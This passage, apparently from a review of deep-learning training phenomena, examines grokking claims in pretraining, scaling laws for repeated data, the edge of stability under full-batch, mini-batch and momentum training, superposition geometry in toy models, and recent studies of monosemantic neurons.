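Ni and colleagues also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words anywhere in a text. Training for 96 epochs without weight decay did them almost no harm. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) investigated why by training models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The validation loss of an ordinary next-token model began to rise after about 10,000 updates, or 28 epochs. Randomly hiding parts of its input prevented this rise and brought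 its performance close to that of a full diffusion model. Hiding different words each time changes the example slightly, which makes many passes somewhat more like a single pass.

In the same experiments, the usual weight decay of 0.1 did not stop an ordinary model from overfitting. Raising it to 0.5 increased the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to about 50%, above the diffusion model's 48.1%. With dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training, the average was 51.3%.

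### Claims of grokking in pretraining

Two recent studies report something like grokking in language-model pretraining, although grokking should not occur in a single pass if there is no gap between training and test loss.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined 10 evenly spaced checkpoints from the nearly single-pass training of OLMoE. This open model has 7 billion parameters and sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on questions about math, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

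Li and colleagues did not find the pattern from toy setups in the model as a whole. They then sorted the training texts by when the model had memorized them and the test questions by when its answers became reliably correct, and paired groups with similar content. Within the pairs, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had leveled off, and the delay was longer for texts memorized later. They call this local grokking, and it happens at different times for different groups.

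In the toy experiments, the network answers the training questions correctly but fails on test questions of the same kind. The delay here is between predicting a text and answering a question on a related subject, which may simply be harder. Low loss also doesn't establish that the model memorized a text in a single pass. As the team acknowledges, loss may converge even on texts the model hasn't reached yet, which most people would call generalization. The team didn't compare the loss on each training group with the loss on held-out text of the same kind. If both fell together, there would be no gap for grokking to close.

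Grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model starts to answer them reliably also guarantees a jump in each group's accuracy curve at that checkpoint, however gradually the model learns. The study's observations about routing are more interesting. After the loss on a set of texts had leveled off, their routes through the experts continued to become more alike, and this correlated with benchmark results. This is evidence that the model kept changing internally, but the change need not be called grokking.

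Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear how much of the effect comes from pretraining, and that the earlier study has no validation split. Their study comes closer to the toy design. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 updates and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

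For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. They counted the pair as exposed if either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise. They then recorded when accuracy on each group reached 80%. Six grammatical datasets remained after they removed those that the models learned too early or never learned well. In five of the six, accuracy reached 80% significantly sooner on the exposed pairs than on the unexposed pairs in at least two of three seeds. To rule out group size as the explanation, they compared each delay between the two groups with the delays in 1,000 random splits of the same sizes.

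However, random splits don't rule out the most likely alternative explanation. Phrases that occur word for word in a sample of web text tend to combine common words in common ways, and these may be easier for a model whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. Timing is another source of doubt, because a pair counts as exposed if its phrase occurs anywhere in the 2,000 updates. A phrase that first appears at update 1,900 is therefore already in the exposed group at update 300. A stronger test would insert randomly chosen phrases into the training text and leave comparable ones out.

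Even if exposure is the cause, the effect differs from toy grokking. Accuracy on both groups rises during the same short period, with one group ahead of the other, and none of the models fits its training data perfectly while staying at chance on everything else. The team's word "analogue" is fair. The study is best read as showing that models learn grammar sooner for familiar phrases than for unfamiliar ones.

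### Scarce text makes repetition ordinary

Language model developers are running short of good text, so it is becoming less reasonable to treat many-epoch training as a peculiarity of small experiments. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth of training sets from 300 billion tokens for GPT-3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3, and cites a projection that public text could run out as early as 2028.

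For some time the standard guide to repetition was a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data. In their formula, U unique tokens repeated R more times after the first pass are worth

U × (1 + R*(1 − exp(−R/R*))), with R* ≈ 15.4

fresh tokens. Four epochs (R = 3) are worth about 3.7 times the unique data, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4 times. The formula only ever levels off, so it can't describe a model that gets worse with further repetition, as overfitted models do.

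Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added an explicit penalty for overfitting. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their formula for the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

where N is the number of parameters. The first three terms treat repeated tokens as if they were fresh, with constants fitted to single-pass runs, and the last term charges for the repetition. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for 16 epochs on 100 million tokens, the charge is P × 15 × 2.5 = 37.5P. With a billion unique tokens it would be a tenth of that.

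Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. But in a single pass, 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. The better value therefore depends on how much a run repeats its data. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute (arithmetic operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
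|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

Each run used the model size and number of epochs that the fitted formula recommended for its weight decay, so these comparisons are between whole recipes rather than weight decay alone. In the third row, the formula recommended 3 billion parameters and 2 epochs for a weight decay of 0.1, and 1 billion parameters and 6 epochs for 1.0. At 0.1, doubling the compute from the second row to the third did not improve the result.

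On this evidence, the weight decay of 1.0 that is usual in toy transformers suits repeated data, whether modular sums or web text. It would be a mistake to use 1.0 for a single pass, or 0.1 for a run that repeats its text many times.

How many times data can usefully be repeated also depends on the size of the dataset, which the four-epoch rule leaves out. Yan and colleagues define the effective reuse rate as the factor by which a dataset of N examples would have to grow for one pass to match K passes over the original. For linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate, they proved that the reuse rate is close to K while K is much smaller than log N, so every pass is nearly as good as new data. Once K is much larger than log N, the reuse rate levels off at a value proportional to log N.

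In the simplest case, where the inputs vary equally in every direction, that ceiling is (log N)/4. Repeated passes over a billion examples would then be worth at most a single pass over about 5.2 billion, and repeated passes over a trillion at most a single pass over about 6.9 trillion. The ceiling rises faster, as a power of N, for data in which a few features are common and most are rare, as in language. In language-model runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the point at which repetition stopped helping rose in proportion to log N. The logarithm in the theory comes from the constant learning rate. With a decaying rate, the ceiling may no longer grow without limit, and Yan and colleagues leave its dependence on N open.

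Ni and colleagues found the same tendency in diffusion language models. With ten times as much unique text, the models could train for about 2.5 times as many epochs before the loss began to rise. Their formula implies that a model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens. This extrapolates far beyond their training runs, and they report that the formula tends to overestimate the best number of epochs.

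Heavy repetition may also bring back behaviors seen in small experiments. A minority of Ni and colleagues' long runs showed double descent, in which validation loss rises and then falls again. Their formula allows for only one descent, so they cut off the second before fitting the formula. Lovelace and colleagues' formula doesn't cover double descent either, so developers who rely on such formulas to decide when to stop repeating data would get no warning of it.

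## Full-batch training and the edge of stability

Full-batch training uses the same examples for every update. This removes the randomness from each update and makes training regular enough for researchers to predict how curved the loss surface will become. They measure this curvature by sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness usually rises to 2/η and stays there. With mini-batches, sharpness settles lower, but a related measure of curvature still ends up near 2/η.

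### Where the threshold comes from

Take a loss with a single weight x and constant curvature a, f(x) = ½ax². Its gradient is ax, so each update gives

x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which for positive a means a < 2/η. Above that value, every update overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight farther from it than before.

Suppose the curvature is 20 and the weight x starts at 1. With a learning rate of 0.09, the threshold is 22.2 and each update multiplies x by −0.8. The weight goes to −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51, and after 20 updates it is about 0.01 from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.11, the threshold is 18.2 and the multiplier is −1.2. The weight goes to −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, and after 20 updates it is 38 away.

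On a quadratic with many weights, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. If a second direction has curvature 1, both learning rates shrink the error in that direction by about a tenth per update, but the run at 0.11 still diverges along the first. Stability therefore depends on the sharpest direction. A network's loss is not quadratic, but a quadratic approximates it near any given weights, so the textbook advice was to keep the learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness.

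### Sharpness rises to the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that networks do not stay below this limit. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 2/600, which sets the limit at 600, sharpness rose through nearly the whole run without reaching it. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

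With a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness reached the threshold of 200 partway through training. At first the network's weights behaved like the diverging quadratic, swinging back and forth along the sharpest direction in ever larger steps. After about 215 updates, the swings were large enough to make the loss spike. But the run recovered, and the loss kept falling unevenly while sharpness hovered at or just above 200. This regime is the edge of stability, and unlike slingshots, it does not depend on rounding.

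The team found the same pattern in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks on the 5,000 images, using both squared error and cross-entropy. It also appeared on a small regression task and in deep linear networks, a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

Avoiding the edge would have taken many more updates. When the team trained a VGG network (a standard convolutional design) with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying stable throughout would require a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates, compared with 329 updates at a learning rate of 0.16.

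Another experiment showed that the learning rate was limiting sharpness. When the team cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only near the new threshold.

The rise in sharpness does depend on other parts of the setup. Sharpness increased less in wide or shallow networks and on easy datasets, so some small experiments may never reach the edge of stability. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually fell again late in training. For two classes, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct answer. It falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the loss flattens as p approaches 1.

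### Why training does not diverge

*Self-Stabilization*, by Damian, Nichani and Lee, explains why gradient descent doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. A swing of size x along the sharpest direction adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. As the swing grows, reducing S lowers the loss by more, so gradient descent starts to move the weights toward regions where S is smaller.

Let y be the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η. A simplified version of their model is

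x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½γx²)

Here α is the rate of progressive sharpening, and γ measures how strongly the swings reduce sharpness. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once x² exceeds 2α/γ, sharpness falls, y eventually becomes negative, and the swings shrink. Progressive sharpening then raises the sharpness again. On a pure quadratic, the curvature never changes, so growing swings would keep growing.

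### Mini-batches and batch sharpness

Cohen and colleagues stated that their result strictly holds only for full-batch gradient descent. With mini-batch SGD, sharpness did not always settle at a fixed value, and smaller batches kept it lower. A researcher looking for sharpness at 2/η in an ordinary training run would usually not find it, and might conclude that there was no instability.

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, argued that this was the wrong quantity to measure, because each update follows the loss on its own mini-batch. If g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B, and E is the average over batches, their batch sharpness is

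E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²]

It measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient.

A training set of two examples shows how full-batch sharpness and batch sharpness can differ. The loss on the first example is 100x² and the loss on the second is 100y², where x and y are two weights. Each example has a curvature of 200 in its own direction, but averaging the losses halves this, so the full-batch sharpness is 100. With batches of one, the batch sharpness is 200. At a learning rate of 0.011, the stability threshold is about 182. Full-batch training multiplies both weights by −0.1 at each update and converges quickly. SGD multiplies one weight by −1.2 at each update and leaves the other unchanged, so it diverges even though the full-batch sharpness is far below the threshold.

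Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. In all three, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value across a range of batch sizes and learning rates η. Full-batch sharpness leveled off below 2/η, and it was lower for smaller batches. They called this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

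A plateau at 2/η is weak evidence by itself, because random noise can produce one. Andreyev and Beneventano give the example of a single weight with curvature 1, where the best value differs between training examples. Mini-batch noise keeps the weight moving forever. Once the size of its fluctuations settles, the ratio of the average squared mini-batch gradient to the average squared full gradient is exactly 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1 this ratio is 20, although the curvature is 1 and the run is stable.

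They therefore changed the settings during training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch caused a catapult, a sudden jump in the loss followed by recovery. Shrinking the batch is the more convincing test because it doesn't change the full-batch loss surface, and hence the full-batch sharpness. The full-batch sharpness was below the threshold before and after the change, so it could not have predicted the jump. The same changes made before batch sharpness reached 2/η caused no catapult.

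They also proved that, on a quadratic approximation, the gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The proof explains why training can't stay far above the threshold, but not why it climbs there.

### Why full-batch sharpness settles lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilization model to mini-batches. Noise adds to the swings at every update. If σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, the average of x² changes by

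E[x²] ← (1 + ηy)² E[x²] + η²σ²

Sharpness holds steady only when the average of x² is 2α/γ. To keep it there despite the added noise, the factor (1 + ηy)² must be less than 1, so y must be negative. Solving for y shows that sharpness settles below 2/η by about

ηγσ² / (4α)

Averaging over more examples reduces the noise variance in proportion to the batch size, so doubling the batch should halve the gap.

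Liao and colleagues tested this on the fully connected network from the 2021 study, with a learning rate of 0.01 and three to five seeds per setting. Sharpness settled at 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap between full-batch and minibatch sharpness scaled as the batch size to the power −1.27, compared with a predicted exponent of −1. In a convolutional network, sharpness dropped much more, from 202 with full-batch training to 131 with batches of 50.

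This supports the mechanism but leaves much of the formula untested. The team could not check the predicted size of the gap because their measurements of α were often negative, and the theory requires a positive value. They attribute the negative values to measuring at the swinging weights instead of along the smooth path that the theory describes. The measured gap also shrank as the learning rate rose, which fits the formula only if α, γ or σ² changes with the learning rate, as the team suggests.

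Two findings by Andreyev and Beneventano fit the account less well. They found no consistent power law in the distance between sharpness and 2/η. And when they added random Gaussian noise to full-batch gradient descent, sharpness still rose to 2/η. It stayed well below 2/η only when the noise came from reweighting the training examples, which makes both the gradient and the Hessian vary from one update to the next. In the formula of Liao and colleagues, only the gradient noise matters. The formula could be compatible with this result if the Gaussian noise was weak along the sharpest direction, but a direct test would need the same σ² in both kinds of run.

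Nor does batch sharpness always settle exactly at 2/η. With batches of 100, Liao and colleagues measured about 183, when the threshold was 200 and the full-batch sharpness was also about 200. (They averaged the curvature ratio over batches, whereas the 2024 definition divides one average by another, which may account for part of the difference.)

The loss function mattered more than the batch size in one of their experiments. With cross-entropy, the convolutional network's sharpness peaked at around 95 and then fell below 20, even with full-batch training. The team concludes that the loss function helps determine whether a network reaches the edge of stability. But they used a learning rate of 0.01, and a rate above about 0.021 would have put the stability threshold below the peak. Cohen and colleagues did reach the edge with cross-entropy in their networks, so the result probably reflects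 this combination of loss and learning rate.

### Momentum can raise or lower the limit

Momentum makes each update a running sum of past gradients, in which each past gradient's weight is multiplied by β at every update. Cohen and colleagues found that it lets full-batch training reach a higher sharpness, 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found the opposite effect for small batches, where batch sharpness settled at only 2(1 − β)/η. The table gives the levels for a learning rate of 0.005 and the common momentum setting of 0.9.

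| Training | Quantity that settles | Level | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, no momentum | sharpness | 2/η | 400 |
| Full batch, momentum | sharpness | 2(1 + β)/η | 760 |
| Mini-batch, no momentum | batch sharpness | 2/η | 400 |
| Small batch, momentum | batch sharpness | 2(1 − β)/η | 40 |

On 8,000 images, batches of up to about 16 counted as small. Larger batches gave values in between, and according to the paper, much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls in this middle range.

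For a single weight whose curvature varies between batches with mean a and variance s², they derived the largest stable learning rate:

1/η_max = a / (2(1 + β)) + s² / (2a(1 − β))

If the curvature is always 100, momentum of 0.9 raises the largest stable learning rate from 0.02 to 0.038. If the curvature varies with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 100, the same momentum lowers it from 0.01 to about 0.0019. Momentum damps a regular back-and-forth swing because successive gradients partly cancel. Random errors cancel less reliably, and each gradient eventually moves the weights by a total of η/(1 − β) times its size, ten times as far as without momentum.

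Interventions again suggest that the limit is real. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.004, raising momentum from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the small-batch level from 50 to 25, and this change caused a catapult. But no one has yet proved that batch sharpness governs stability when training uses momentum, except indirectly for small batches.

### Which part belonged to full-batch training

The rule that full-batch sharpness settles at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, is specific to full-batch gradient descent without momentum, and changing only the batch size can break it. The broader edge-of-stability pattern, in which curvature grows until the learning rate limits it, also occurs with mini-batches, but researchers have to measure a different quantity to see it.

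Cohen and colleagues limited their claim to full-batch training and noted that practitioners almost never train that way, so their original finding is not an artifact in the sense used here. They also made no claim that sharpness affects generalization, which is part of a separate dispute about large-batch training. But using the full-batch number to choose a learning rate for SGD would be a mistake, as would treating low full-batch sharpness as proof that a run is stable.

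Batch sharpness can differ from sharpness even when the batch is the whole dataset. In that case it is the curvature along the gradient, which equals sharpness only if the gradient points in the sharpest direction. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) plots both in full-batch runs. Sharpness climbed gradually, while curvature along the gradient barely changed at first and then jumped to the threshold.

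### How far the evidence reaches

The direct evidence for batch sharpness comes from image classification with squared error, on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, in networks no larger than a ResNet18. Language models differ in task, loss and optimizer, and calculating their Hessians takes a lot of compute.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pretraining runs. Their models had 43 to 787 million parameters, and most runs used AdamW. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at various learning rates. Before simulating, they added enough curvature to cancel any downward curvature, since a quadratic that curves downward in some direction diverges at every learning rate. They counted a model as at the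 edge if the lowest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was close to that of the real run. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

By this test, many of the checkpoints were at the edge, with two regular exceptions. Training left the edge when the learning rate fell far enough, as it usually does toward the end of pretraining. When the batch was too small, training also stayed away from the edge after the early phase. This small-batch result seems to conflict with the image experiments, where batch sharpness reached 2/η even with very small batches. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different optimizers and define the edge differently, but "ordinary training happens at the edge" is too strong a summary of either.

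Training can continue past the edge of stability. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the simulations diverged at only about a tenth of the real learning rate, but the actual runs continued. They finished with a higher loss than runs at better-chosen learning rates.

The Muon optimizer seems to require yet another measure. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) covers models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on fresh mini-batches. An effective curvature repeatedly stayed near the level at which an update would stop lowering the loss, but this was not the level given by a generalized form of sharpness.

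The largest model studied in this line of work is the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open language model. Kalra and colleagues measured its sharpness at saved checkpoints by finding the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, then dividing 2 by that rate. This takes only five or six evaluations of the loss, without computing the Hessian. This measure fell quickly at first and then rose through the rest of a pretraining run of 4 trillion tokens. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raises the stability threshold, so the measurements show progressive sharpening at this size but not that the model was training at the edge of stability.

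## Feature geometry in models with very few hidden dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as "written in French". Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a network can represent more features than that by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition. In very small models, the overlapping directions form pentagons and other regular shapes. Much wider models still have the overlap, but the shapes depend heavily on the setup.

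### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses n feature values x into m hidden numbers h and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Because the network uses the same matrix for both steps, feature i leaks into output j in proportion to the dot product wᵢ · wⱼ, an effect called interference. The features are artificial and independent. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

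The simplest case has two features in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, as long as only one is active. If both are active, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, the outputs are 0.1 and 0. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the two features become sparser, the ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while any linear readout misses at least half.

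Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two hidden dimensions on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two antipodal pairs (the features in each pair point in opposite directions). At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

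### Inside the pentagon

Suppose a model with no bias represents five features as directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, each output is the cosine of the angle between its own feature's direction and feature 1's direction.

| Feature | Angle | Output before ReLU | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 72° | 0.309 | 0.309 |
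| 3 and 4 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 |

The ReLU sets the two larger leaks to zero because they are negative, which reduces the squared error from 2(0.309²) + 2(0.809²) = 1.5 to 2(0.309²) = 0.19.

A negative bias can remove the remaining leaks, but it makes the outputs for weaker features too small. With a bias of −0.447 and directions lengthened to 1.203, an active feature with a value of 1 gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbors give 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. But a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28. The trained networks ended up with a compromise, a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

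The pentagon fails when several features are active. If features 1 and 3 both equal 1, the model outputs only 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent. At 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features and 33% have exactly one, so the arrangement is still worthwhile.

### Shapes in thirty dimensions

The shapes are not confined to models with two or three hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature got:

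Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. For a pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. As sparsity varied, the fractions clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (cubes with one face twisted). Each shape had one to three dimensions of its own, perpendicular to those of the other shapes, so a 30-dimensional model resembled a collection of tiny models.

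*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this regularity. It proves that when the features' fractions add up to the number of available dimensions, the features must separate into such independent groups, which can be classified by their symmetries.

Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably "at least partly idiosyncratic to the toy model". Two of their observations support this caution. With two hidden dimensions, they had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss, because gradient descent often got stuck in a worse geometry. The pentagon is therefore the best solution they found, and a single run may not produce it. When they made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed from the pentagon to two antipodal pairs,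 with the rare feature left out.

### Replacing the ReLU with a square

Antipodal pairs work because the ReLU discards negative leaks. A quadratic activation, which squares its input, makes them positive. Suppose the network has to output the square of each feature, all feature directions have length 1, and there is no bias. A feature i with a value of 1 then leaks (wᵢ · wⱼ)² into output j. For an antipodal pair this is 1, so the network's output is the same whichever of the two features is active.

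A ReLU network can represent four features in two dimensions as two antipodal pairs, with no interference when only one feature is active. If squaring replaces the ReLU, the squared leaks, summed over all four features, total 4 for the antipodal pairs but reach their minimum of 2 for directions at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Reversing any of these directions doesn't change the leaks. Five features would still do best on the lines from a regular pentagon's center through its corners, so squaring doesn't eliminate every regular shape. This calculation covers only inputs with one active feature, and training may not find the optimum.

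### Features that occur together

Real features are correlated, and Elhage and colleagues found that correlation affects the directions features take. Features that always occurred together were perpendicular when the model had enough hidden dimensions and lay side by side when it didn't. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of network on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and each input recorded which of them occurred in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Interference can help here when words often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, because a leak from one into the other's output is then usually right.

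In a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they appear alongside. Principal component analysis, a linear method for finding the main patterns of variation, produced the same circle directly from the word data. The circle therefore reflects correlations in the text and does not require a ReLU. Researchers have found similar circles of months in language models, and the idea that features spread as far apart as possible doesn't explain them.

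With 200 hidden dimensions, related words also formed clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. They argue that filtering out interference requires every direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths of 10,000 directions add up to about 10,000. A linear solution that exploits the correlations needs a total equal only to the number of hidden dimensions, so weight decay favors it. The evidence for the clusters is mostly visual, from a method of drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that can exaggerate gaps between groups.

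Prieto and colleagues trained networks of different widths on the same 12 features, whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten it used antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. Since the arrangement changed with width while the data stayed the same, neither the circle nor the pairs can be a fixed property of the features.

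### Ten thousand features

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, returned to independent features but used 10,000 of them, with an average of 50 active in each input. Although all the features were equally important and frequent, narrow networks divided them into two groups, one whose directions had substantial length and one whose directions had length close to zero. Guo and colleagues call this partial representation. As width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature, which they call full representation. Both phases involve superposition, because the network always represented more features than it had dimensions.

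The transition comes from a trade-off. Leaving a feature out costs a fixed amount of error, while representing it adds interference that shrinks as the network gets wider. Let E be the average number of active features. Active values in these experiments ranged from 0 to 2, for which the theory gives the following errors per feature:

left out: (4/3) · E/n

represented: (2/3) · E² ln(n/E) / (mn)

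These are equal at a width of m = ½ E ln(n/E), or about 132. But each added feature also increases the interference on all the others, which doubles the width at which full representation pays off:

m* ≈ E ln(n/E) = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 50 × 5.3 = 265

The critical width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the total number of features. Multiplying the total by ten would raise the critical width only to about 380, while doubling the number active at once would raise it to about 460.

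The figure of 265 is a rough estimate. It comes from a limit in which the active features are numerous but still a tiny share of the total, and the measurements that Guo and colleagues plot for full representation start at a width of 350. The simple formula also wrongly implies that more variable feature values raise the critical width, whereas in the experiments they lowered it. A fuller numerical version of the theory correctly predicts the decrease.

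The overlap itself follows a rule that covers both the pentagon and the wide networks. For n directions of equal length in m dimensions, the average squared cosine between two of them can't be much lower than

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n features share m dimensions, with n at least m, the mean squared cosine between pairs of feature directions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). For five features in two dimensions, this minimum is 3/8, which a regular pentagon reaches. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.0009, so a typical pair can be within about two degrees of perpendicular. When n is much larger than m, the minimum is close to 1/m. Trained networks with directions of equal length reached this minimum, and above the critical width their loss also fell roughly as 1/m.

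Overlapping representation and interference that falls with width therefore persist at larger scale. The evidence for named shapes, such as the pentagon, is much narrower. These shapes occupy one to three dimensions at a time, and they depend on the activation function and on features that are independent and alike. In the networks with 10,000 features, the interference on each feature was the sum of many small overlaps. At smaller widths it nearly followed a bell curve, which a few neighbors at fixed angles would not produce. At larger widths it leaned toward negative values, which the ReLU can discard, so the principle behind the pentagon still applies to a small extent.

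This does not make the polytopes an artifact in the sense used here, because Elhage and colleagues did not present them as a general property of networks. A claim that language models store features in pentagons would need separate evidence. The wide experiments are also limited because they leave out the varied correlations that produced the circles and clusters in real text.

### Neurons with one main role

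Superposition became popular largely as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. In late 2026, several studies reported that such neurons are less common in trained models than researchers had thought.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Of these, roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

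Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, an image classifier that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were interpretable. If that result holds up, much of the difficulty in interpreting that layer was an artifact of the architecture and of weak inspection tools, although researchers had blamed a shortage of neurons.

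Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of a newer Qwen model, found that most neurons have either one role or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are genuinely polysemantic. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the test from one model to 23. Larger models generally needed more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. The reply does not yet test the 90% estimate.

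*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is the Gospel writer. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The 1% figure describes what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's estimate of how many neurons have one job overall.

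These findings weaken one argument for superposition, that neurons look like arbitrary mixtures of features because the network has run out of space. The argument was already inconclusive because, as Shi and colleagues note, rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neurons' axes makes the neurons polysemantic without making the features overlap. With two features and two neurons, a 45° rotation makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere.

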